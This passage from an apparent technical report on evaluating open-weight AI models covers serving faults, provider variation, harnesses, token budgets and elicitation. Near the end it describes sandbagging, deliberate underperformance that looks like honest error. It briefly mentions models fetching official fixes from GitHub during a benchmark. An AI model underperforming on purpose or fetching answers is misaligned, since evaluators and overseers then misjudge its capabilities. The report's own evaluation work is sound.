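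A chat template turns a conversation into the exact text format the model learned in training, with markers for each speaker's turn. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that in a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service but 218 on vLLM, a popular serving program. The main cause was a missing marker at the start of the model's turn. Without it, K2 carried on the conversation as plain text instead of replying. A second fault put a scrap of program code into the prompt wherever an earlier message was empty.

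The third fault was in the parser, the code that reads the model's tool calls. K2 sometimes labelled a call `search:2` instead of `functions.search:2`, and the parser then discarded the whole call. After Moonshot corrected the template, K2 on vLLM made 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325.

Sampling settings control how the model picks each token. A temperature below 1 favours the likeliest tokens more strongly, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-p keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, a top-p of 0.95 keeps the first three. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot blames wrong settings for a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users reported after K2 Thinking's release. The right value can also vary by task. For K3, Moonshot used a top-p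 of 0.95 on single-step questions and 1.0 on tasks with many steps.

Length limits can cut a model off before it answers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, and some providers allow fewer. Featherless AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) page lists K3 with a context limit of 32,000 tokens, about a thirtieth of what the model can handle.

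Some harnesses drop a model's reasoning between turns and keep only its visible replies. Moonshot's model card for K3 includes an example in which the model lists five numbers in its reasoning, tells the user three of them and then has to name the other two. It can name them only if the harness has passed back its earlier reasoning.

The serving software can also contain mistakes. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes one in SGLang, another serving program. An early version of SGLang's K3 code used a slightly incorrect formula, and the model's internal state gradually drifted while every output still looked right.

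Most of the other faults leave signs in the transcripts:

| Fault | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Too much quantization | Normal short answers, but slips, repetition or nonsense in long ones |
| Wrong chat template | The model continues the user's message, or the prompt contains stray code |
| Wrong sampling settings | Endless repetition or erratic wording, and logged settings that differ from the developer's |
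| Length limit too low | Empty replies, or replies that stop in mid-sentence |
| Dropped reasoning | Repeated tool calls, or a plan that the model abandons without explanation |
| Faulty tool-call parser | A tool call that appears as ordinary text and gets no result |
| Lost reasoning setting | The same performance at low, medium and high effort |
| Overloaded provider | Error messages that the harness counts as wrong answers |

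### What CAISI's reproduction checks can establish

CAISI ran both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the parameters from Hugging Face and sent nothing to the developers' services. It followed the developers' recommendations for context length, output limit, temperature, top-p, system prompt and amount of reasoning, and it kept the reasoning between turns.

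For GLM-5.2, CAISI chose FP8, an eight-bit format, over the 16-bit version. A listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for providers, suggested that Z.ai served its own customers in FP8. CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a maths contest. For V4 Pro, it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond only.

GPQA-Diamond is a reasonable choice for such a check because Epoch AI found no significant difference between its own GPQA scores and those reported by the developers of leading models. A match rules out gross faults, such as a broken template or a limit that cuts off many answers, but not small ones. With 198 questions and a score near 90%, the standard error is about two points, so a fault that lowers the score by two points could easily go unnoticed. Epoch AI measured a six-point spread between settings with gpt-oss, and even that wasn't statistically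 significant. Running the test several times and averaging the results makes the check more sensitive.

GPQA-Diamond has one turn and no tools, so it can't reveal a faulty tool-call parser or reasoning dropped between turns. AIME 2026 requires longer responses, which are more likely to expose damage from quantization, but it doesn't test tool use either.

Rare tool faults matter most in long runs. If 1% of tool calls fail at random, a run of 200 calls has only a 13% chance of avoiding every failure (0.99^200). That length is realistic, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* model card advertises runs of 200 to 300 calls. Models can often recover from a failed call, but each recovery uses tokens.

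This weakness affects two of the three tests on which V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 most clearly, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, because both require tools. V4 Pro's 74% on SWE-bench Verified is good evidence against a severe tool fault, since CAISI used the same agent program for that benchmark as for the other two. But PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond had twice the token budget, which gives a rare fault more chances to lower the score. Nothing in the results points to such a fault, and CAISI could test for one by trying to reproduce a score that DeepSeek obtained with tools.

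A fuller procedure would start with the cheapest checks:

1. Download the developer's own files and record their version, since developers sometimes correct a template after release.
2. Apply the recommended settings and confirm in the logs that the serving software used them.
3. Read the exact text that the model receives in a few conversations, including one with tool calls and earlier reasoning.
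4. Reproduce a published score on short questions, then one on questions that need long answers.
5. Send the same public tool-use requests to this copy and to the developer's service, and compare the calls.
6. Reproduce a published score on a long task with tools, using the developer's harness.

### How much providers differ

Epoch AI concludes that the provider is the largest source of variation in scores, especially for open-weight models. It ran several of these models on GPQA-Diamond four times through each of several providers, and scores differed between providers for every model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* notes that Epoch compared 15 providers for one of the models, Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Providers handled this model noticeably worse than older ones such as Qwen3, which is a problem for evaluators because they usually want to test a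 model soon after its release.

Some of these differences reflect busy servers rather than altered models. Epoch AI marked a question wrong after three failed retries, which it wouldn't normally do when publishing a model's score. A tester who kept retrying until every question had a reply would see smaller differences.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests tool use by sending 4,000 requests to each provider and comparing the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures whether the model calls a tool on the same requests. Precision is the share of the provider's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the provider also made. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). After the fixes, K2 on vLLM had a precision of 82.0% and a recall of 85.2%, for an F1 score of 83.6%. The verifier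 also measures the share of tool calls in the required format.

These are some of the results from November 2025:

| Model | Provider | F1 score | Tool calls | In the right format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | Moonshot | reference | 1,958 | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Fireworks | at least 73% | 1,703 | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Together | at least 73% | 1,893 | 85% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 68% | 3,657 | 83% |
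| K2 0905 | Moonshot | reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| K2 0905 | Groq | 70% | 1,042 | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Nebius | 51% | 644 | 84% |

An F1 score of 100% isn't a realistic target, because the model's choices are partly random. When Moonshot compared repeated runs of K2 Thinking on its own service, the average score was only 76%. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 73% for that model and above 80% for K2 0905.

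Six of the K2 0905 set-ups, including vLLM and SGLang, called tools at about the right times but got the format right in only 72% to 76% of calls. These format errors probably share a cause. On vLLM, the model sometimes called tools that weren't provided in the current request, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with an "Enforcer", which limits the model to the tools provided.

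A test of the most the model can do should include software like the Enforcer, because anyone who downloads the model can add it. The Enforcer corrects mistakes that the parameters alone would produce, which arguably makes the model look better than it is. For a fair comparison, the closed reference model should get the same help if its own service doesn't already provide it.

Moonshot has a commercial interest in these results, since it competes with the providers it grades and treats its own service as the standard. But it publishes the testing program and half of the requests, so others can check the scores. Its newer Kimi Vendor Verifier adds tests of settings, images, long maths answers and programming. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

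### Model Equality Testing

An outsider can also check whether a provider's copy of a model produces text like the original's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a statistical test of whether two collections of text could have come from the same model. The tester generates one collection by running the published parameters and buys the other from the provider, using the same prompts and settings for both.

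The test counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. "The cat sat on the mat" and "The cat lay on a mat" match at four of six. The tester calculates the average number of matches between pairs of reference replies, adds the average for pairs of provider replies, and subtracts twice the average for mixed pairs. If the averages are 12, 12 and 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. Two identical models would give a result near zero. To see whether chance could explain a 6, the tester repeats the calculation many times with both sets of replies drawn from the reference model. If fewer than 5% of those results are 6 or more, the tester concludes that the provider's model differs.

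In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantization or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit parameters. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of the swaps within Meta's Llama family.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and flagged a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. The test flagged 11 of the 31, while fewer than one would be expected by chance. Each check cost under a dollar. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

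A flagged service isn't necessarily worse. On HumanEval, the distance between two versions explained only 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.392). A watermark, for example, could change the wording without making the model less capable. The test is therefore more useful for identifying services that need a closer look than for correcting their scores. It also requires a correctly run copy of the model for comparison.

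Honest providers use different software and settings, which can cause false alarms in tests for model substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this and wrongly flagged no more than 6.9% of samples from any of 26 honest services. When only a tenth of the replies came from another model, it caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. *AgentProv* (2026) compares models by the tools they choose rather than by their wording. A dishonest provider may still escape detection by recognising unusual test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out.

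### Where to run the model

Testers have the most control when they host the model themselves. They know which parameters they are running, can read the exact prompts and don't have to show private questions to anyone else. But they have to find their own configuration errors, and large models need expensive hardware.

The developer's service is usually the best guide to how the model should behave. But it may include extra software, such as the Enforcer, that the download lacks, and it may add safety filters that someone running the model privately could leave out. Epoch AI warns that developers' services often protect customers' data less well than third-party services do. A government testing a model's hacking ability would find it hard to justify sending the tasks to the developer.

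Third-party providers keep the questions from the developer, but the provider still sees them, and the quality varies. For small jobs, they are often cheaper than renting hardware. Modal charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, while Hyperstack ran the model on rented hardware for $64 an hour. Ignoring input charges, $64 buys about 4.3 million output tokens from Modal. LMSYS reached about 423 tokens per second for a single task, or 1.5 million an hour, so renting is cheaper only for testers who run many tasks at once.

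Testers can combine these options. They can send public questions to the developer's service to learn how the model should behave, then run the private tests on their own copy once it behaves the same way.

### Kimi K3

With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 is hard to host even for well-funded evaluators. AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the parameters. They ran only a "selective set" of hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't describe further. They tested K3 on one benchmark, ExploitBench, and one cyber range, "The Last Ones".

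The overall estimate of K3's hacking ability comes only from ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, all about developing exploits. AISI and CAISI give this estimate a wider confidence interval than the estimates for other models, which draw on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for the possibility that K3 would do better or worse at the kinds of hacking that ExploitBench leaves out.

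Others can host Kimi K3 because Moonshot released its parameters, but doing so is difficult. Hyperstack measured the download at 1,561 GB. A server with eight H200 GPUs has about 1,130 GB of memory, so vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) instructions specify two such servers. One server with eight newer B300 GPUs is enough. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* page offers a compressed version that needs at least 610 GB, or less than two bits per parameter. A low score from that version would be poor evidence about the model Moonshot released.

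K3's design also makes mistakes more likely. Most serving programs are built for models that store information about each token and never change it. But 69 of K3's 93 attention layers keep a fixed-size memory and overwrite it at every token. The SGLang developers had to rebuild much of their software to handle this, and their early formula error was in the code that updates that memory. An evaluator who tested K3 in its first week could have run into similar errors without seeing any sign of them in the output.

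Moonshot released the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training. Testers need the same hardware as for K3, but developers have had more than three months to fix the serving software.

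## Prompts, tools and token budgets

A correctly hosted model can still score below its best if testers give it an unsuitable prompt, poor tools or too few tokens. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved models as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would. These settings can bias a comparison if they help one model more than the other.

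### Prompt and answer format

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on three maths contests using a prompt from Z.ai. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact final answer and a confidence score, in that order, and contains no mathematics. CAISI reports that scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt.

That drop is enough to change the conclusion. On OTIS-AIME, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2 might have scored between 89% and 94% and looked clearly worse than Opus 4.8. CAISI doesn't explain the drop. The model may have solved the problems but given its answers in a form the grader missed, or the prompt's request for an explanation may have made it work more carefully.

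CAISI probably didn't give the other models this prompt. Its scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on these contests match those in its earlier evaluation of V4 Pro to the nearest point, so it seems to have reused them. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve, but the prompt might account for GLM-5.2's lead of a point or two over V4 Pro on two of the contests.

Prompts can also change the gap between closed models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three of them on 15 customer-service tasks. With ordinary tool calls, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved one more task than Claude Haiku 4.5. With solved examples in the prompt, the lead grew to three tasks. All three models scored lowest with ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and GPT-4o solved four fewer tasks. Chance could explain much of this, since each model attempted each task only once.

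### Reasoning effort

Many models let the tester choose how much they reason before they answer. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of governments that includes the UK and the US), says that more reasoning generally raises both scores and costs. The trade-off varies by subject and can be especially strong in advanced mathematics.

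The effect may also depend on the harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, but rose by two to three points in two larger ones, Claude Code and OpenCode. Each task counts for 2.2 points, so the increases mean little, and the fall is only about five tasks.

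Developers tend to publish scores from the highest effort setting. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot AI ran all of Kimi K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests. Those scores are a reasonable guide to the most K3 can do, but a company that plans to save money by running K3 at low effort should test it at that setting.

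### Number of attempts

Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a task in one attempt, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. To estimate it, testers run each task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the successes, *c*. For one task,

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain no success. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

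The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks, with ten runs per task. Model A solves six of the tasks every time and never solves the other four. Model B solves each task in four of its ten runs.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 40% | 97.6% |

For Model B, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible sets of five runs, and only C(6, 5) = 6 of them contain no success, so pass@5 is 1 − 6/252. Extra attempts don't help Model A, because it either always or never solves a task.

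The choice of measure can change how Kimi K3 compares with GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. Their pass@1 estimates are 10% and 30%, but both have a pass@10 of 100%. A defender who only needs to know whether a model can ever complete the attack would get the same answer for both.

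On its short hacking tasks, AISI gave each model five attempts but reported the average success rate, which estimates pass@1. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on that measure, but the two might differ if an attacker needed only one success in five attempts.

### Tools

Strong models can often manage without a particular tool. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the command line in another. In both tests, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hard tasks. The file editor that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest for programming tests may therefore matter less than it seems, at least for a strong model that can edit files from the command line.

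Tools that manage memory can matter more. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a long task may overflow it. Many harnesses therefore use compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a shorter version. Mini-SWE-agent does not, and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B filled its context window in 11 of 45 runs with that harness. Most of those runs were on tasks the model also failed in the other harnesses, so compaction would have saved few of them. But Liu and Han cite another study in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score with a window of only 20,000 tokens.

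Liu and Han gave the models no web access because, in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

### The harness

The choice of harness can make an open-weight model look nearly level with a closed one or far behind it. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. These are the average scores for the closed GPT-5.6 Sol and two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3:

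| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | K3 minus Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 71.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | −11.6 |
| Codex | 69.8 | 68.6 | 65.1 | −4.7 |
| OpenCode | 71.0 | 70.3 | 69.5 | −1.5 |
| OpenClaw | 73.1 | 67.4 | 67.3 | −5.8 |
| Hermes | 71.2 | 66.3 | 68.2 | −3.0 |
| Goose | 71.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 | −4.5 |
| Nanobot | 66.5 | 61.8 | 65.2 | −1.3 |

The order of the two open-weight models changes too. GLM-5.3 leads K3 by nearly nine points in Claude Code and trails it by about two in Hermes. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise.

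K3's low score in Claude Code probably isn't due to chance, because an earlier Kimi model had a similar problem. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Kimi-K2.7-Code three times on each AI research task. Its average score, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.055 higher in Moonshot's own harness and 0.046 higher in OpenCode than in Claude Code. OpenCode has no special connection to Moonshot, so Kimi models may just work badly in Claude Code. The best of three runs varied less between harnesses, by at most 0.035 for any model, and Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi kept the same order in every harness.

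A closed model can be more sensitive to the choice of harness than an open-weight one. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex, while the open-weight GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point across harnesses. The gap between the two models would therefore be more than 20 points smaller if both were tested in Codex than if both were tested in Claude Code.

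Other studies find much smaller effects. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), the scores of seven of nine models varied by no more than 2.3 points across harnesses. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that, across many benchmarks, the difference between the best and worst models is 5.2 times the difference between the best and worst harnesses. Harness effects are small relative to the wide gap between strong and weak models, but a few points can still decide whether two nearly equal models appear to match.

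Liu and Han come closest to reconciling these results. They ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hard tasks, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. No harness was best for every model. OpenCode trailed the other two by eight to nine points with Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of tasks, but it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the hard ones.

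Transcripts suggest that the Qwen result may come from how each harness handled replies that reached the length limit. Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. When the researchers raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 runs. That rise could still be due to chance, but it suggests that some large harness effects come from faults that testers can find and fix.

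### Token budget

A token budget limits how long a model can keep working. On hacking tasks, it can affect the result more than several months of AI progress. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured this effect using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Testers run the model on tasks of different lengths, fit a curve to its success rate and find the length at which the curve falls to that probability.

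Lyptus used 291 tasks and worked with ten security professionals. GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also estimated that time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open-weight models were 5.7 months behind closed ones. At that pace, a rise from 3.1 to 10.5 hours would take about ten months. Testers comparing an open-weight model with a closed one could therefore hide the lag or nearly triple it by giving only one of them the larger budget.

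The extra tokens may not explain the whole gain. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short summary of the study, Lyptus gave the larger budget only to tasks that the model had failed. A second attempt can raise the score even with the same budget. If a model solves half its tasks by luck on the first attempt and half of the rest on the second, its score rises from 50% to 75%. To separate the two effects, testers would also have to rerun the failures at two million tokens.

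AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found a similar pattern without this complication. Models had a compaction tool and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate, and models solved about 8% of tasks only after passing 10 million tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a small budget can hide progress. In AISI's tests on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

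These results are for hacking. AISI notes that work by METR, a research nonprofit that measures time horizons in software engineering, suggests that large token budgets may stop helping on some programming tasks.

AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress on its short tasks. It says the limit understates what frontier models can do but keeps results comparable over time. The low limit also delays saturation. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons.

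### Weighted tokens and equal cost

Token budgets are hard to compare because a harness resends the instructions and the conversation so far to the model at each step. Services usually charge less for this repeated text because they can reuse some of the earlier processing.

CAISI deals with this by counting weighted tokens. Output counts at 100%, unique input at 23% and total input, including repeats, at 2%. Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens over 100 steps and receives 200,000 tokens of new material. With all the repeats, its total input is 15 million tokens. The weighted total is

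100,000 + 0.23 × 200,000 + 0.02 × 15,000,000 = 446,000.

This run would fit within the 500,000 weighted tokens that CAISI allows on SWE-bench Verified. A tester who counted every token equally would record 15.1 million tokens for the same run, six times AISI's limit for short tasks. Two evaluators' budgets can be compared only if both explain how they count tokens.

The method of counting tokens can also favour one harness over another. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Over 100 steps, this text would take up two thirds of Claude Code's budget under a limit of 2.5 million tokens if every token counted equally. With CAISI's weights, it would take up less than a tenth of a 500,000-token budget.

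Equal weighted budgets can still differ in cost, because prices differ between models. For repeated input, GLM-5.3-Flash's developer charges 29% of the normal input price and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's charges 3%, so no single set of token weights can match both. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.6 and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, so $85 would buy about 185 million tokens with GLM-5.2.

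Comparing models at equal token budgets tests how well each uses the same amount of text, while comparing them at equal cost tests what a buyer or an attacker gets for the same money. The equal-cost comparison usually favours cheap open-weight models.

The harness also affects cost. On the 45 hard tasks, each success with GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the success rate. A test of value for money should therefore run each model in a harness that is economical for that model.

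### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

Testers can give every model the same prompt, harness and budget, or look for the settings that work best for each one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring all models the same way and choosing the other settings to fit the purpose of the test.

Testing models with identical settings shows which one does better in a particular set-up. A company needs to know this if it has built a product around one harness and wants to replace the model inside it. If the company can't switch from Claude Code, K3's Harness-Bench score of 60.0 in Claude Code is more relevant than its 69.5 in OpenCode.

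Tuning the settings for each model shows the most that each can do. A government usually needs to know this about an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can choose the harness, change the prompt and spend as much as they like. In its elicitation protocol, AISI notes that malicious users differ in skill, knowledge and computing resources. A tester should therefore specify how capable an attacker the settings represent.

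On Harness-Bench, K3 trails GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.3 to 11.6 points when both models use the same harness, depending on the harness. When each model uses its best harness, the gap is 3.6 points (73.1 for Sol in OpenClaw, 69.5 for K3 in OpenCode). The second comparison is closer to a test of maximum ability, although taking the highest of seven scores slightly inflates both results.

Identical settings can also favour the models the testers had when they built the harness. Testers run a model, see what goes wrong and adjust the instructions, tool formats and limits until it works. If they mostly used closed models, the harness will suit those models, and an open-weight model tested later has to run in a harness that wasn't adjusted for it. Training can also make a model depend on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points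 in another.

Models don't always do best in their developer's harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 in DeepSeek's own harness, about the same as in the other harnesses.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that evaluators should at least disclose the harness, and discusses using the same harness for all models. It reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with a harness from its developer, xAI, than with a public one.

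Choosing a harness for each model may bring only a modest gain once testers have avoided bad combinations of model and harness. Yao and colleagues chose harnesses on one set of tasks and measured the result on another. Compared with using the best single harness for every model, choosing one for each raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points and barely changed the average score. These results are averaged across ten models, however, and a model like K3 could lose much more if the shared harness were Claude Code.

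CAISI combines the two approaches. It gives all models the same ReAct agent and the same weighted token budget for programming and capture-the-flag tasks. But it runs GLM-5.2 with the model's recommended sampling settings, maximum reasoning effort and Z.ai's maths prompt. GLM-5.2's maths scores are therefore closer to its best than its PortBench scores are, because CAISI reports no tuning of the harness to the model for PortBench.

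### Tuning both models fairly

Testers should tune the settings on tasks that don't count towards the final score. Otherwise they may choose a prompt that happens to suit the scored tasks and overestimate the model's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests exploring with two to five tasks, using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and saving the other 20–30% for the final test.

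That split works poorly for a small benchmark. A quarter of AISI's 70 short tasks is about 18, and the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 12 points. Testers with so few tasks would do better to tune on a similar public benchmark and save the whole private set for the final comparison.

AISI's protocol recommends starting with a baseline and a pilot study, so that testers can tell whether a change helps. It also recommends reporting changes that don't work, so that others don't repeat them. Changing one setting at a time makes the cause of an improvement easier to identify.

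Testers should put the same effort into elicitation for both models, measured in working hours and in the number of settings tried. In a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR spent about one working day on elicitation for each model, less than it had spent on some earlier ones. It warned that another harness might bring out much more of their ability. If the reference model has already had weeks of tuning, the testers should either tune the open-weight model for as long or use a simple set-up for both.

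Testers should then read transcripts of failed runs. Some failures are weak evidence of a model's ability, such as those caused by a truncated instruction, a misplaced answer or a model stopping with most of its budget left. Others come from wrong reasoning or missing knowledge. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* recommends correcting failures that are easy to fix, even during the final test. It warns that this takes a lot of work and can exaggerate a model's ability if testers excuse real mistakes. When comparing two models, testers should set the rules for excusing failures in advance and apply them to both, ideally without knowing which model produced each transcript.

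Testers should plot each model's score against its token budget. They can run each task just once with the largest budget they can, record how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded, and work out what it would have scored with smaller budgets. A logarithmic scale for tokens makes it easier to see whether the curve is levelling off.

If both curves are flat at the end, more tokens are unlikely to change the comparison. If one is still rising, that model's score is only a lower bound. The curves may also cross, with one model ahead at two million tokens and the other at 50 million, in which case an accurate report has to show both curves in full.

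To set a practical limit on the budget, AISI describes a measure from the security company Irregular called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that are already stuck. The most economical budget is the one with the lowest cost per success, but a harder task may need a larger budget.

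### How much AISI may have underestimated GLM-5.2

AISI says its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" the maximum ability of open-weight models because it did not tune the set-up for them. One of its checks suggests the error isn't large. When AISI raised the token limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million and used all 96 tasks instead of 70, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. GLM-5.2 was still comparable to Opus 4.6, so a tight token limit doesn't explain its four-month lag on these tasks.

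The check is coarse, though, because the next frontier models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were far stronger. GLM-5.2 could have gained several points more than Opus 4.6 without reaching them, so the matching model would have stayed the same even though the gap had changed.

More tokens also can't correct for an unsuitable prompt or harness. AISI's "slightly" is a judgement about those settings, which it didn't measure. The judgement is plausible because Yao and colleagues found a small average gain from choosing a harness for each model, but K3's result in Claude Code shows that a poor combination of model and harness can lower a score by about ten points. AISI could settle this by running GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 in two or three other harnesses.

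The lag of almost seven months on "The Last Ones" is less certain. The check at 50 million tokens covered only the short tasks, and GLM-5.2's average run on the range stalled after step 11. If it stalled because it handled a long conversation poorly, better compaction might get it further. But AISI found that recent models are still improving at 100 million tokens on this range, so a larger budget could also help Opus 4.6 and leave the lag unchanged or widen it.

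## Refusals, removed knowledge and fine-tuning

Better prompts and larger token budgets may not reveal everything an open-weight model can do. The model may refuse the task, it may never have learned the material, its developer may have removed the material, or it may perform below its ability. Testers need to know the cause of a poor result, because people who download the model can overcome some of these obstacles far more easily than others.

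### Evidence for each cause

Refusals are usually visible in the transcripts, but they depend on how testers word the task. CAISI sent 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose to GLM-5.2, and the model refused most of them. It refused none of ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests the same kind of skill without stating a malicious purpose. Refusals therefore probably don't explain why GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the full benchmark while Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%.

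A model that lacks knowledge tries to answer but gets the facts wrong. Testers can check for this by putting the facts in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text about sensitive biology. They wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a research paper. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, so they had lacked the information rather than the ability to use it.

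Testing a finished model cannot show whether its developer filtered a topic out of the training data or never had any text about it, because the model learned nothing about the topic either way. Finding out requires the developer's records or a second model trained without the filter.

Developers can also suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. O'Brien's team did this with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a topic. The treated models did badly even when the prompt included the abstract. But the effect soon faded when the researchers trained the models further, even on unrelated Wikipedia articles.

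Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is the hardest cause to recognise, because the answers can look like a weaker model's honest mistakes.

| Cause of the low score | Transcripts | Facts added to the prompt | Further training on good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines | Little help | Large gain once the refusals stop |
| Material never learned, or filtered out beforehand | Real attempts with wrong facts | Large gain | Slow gain, or none |
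| Material suppressed after training | Wrong or confused answers | Little help | Fast gain |
| Underperformance | Plausible mistakes | Unclear | Often a fast gain |

### How to count refusals

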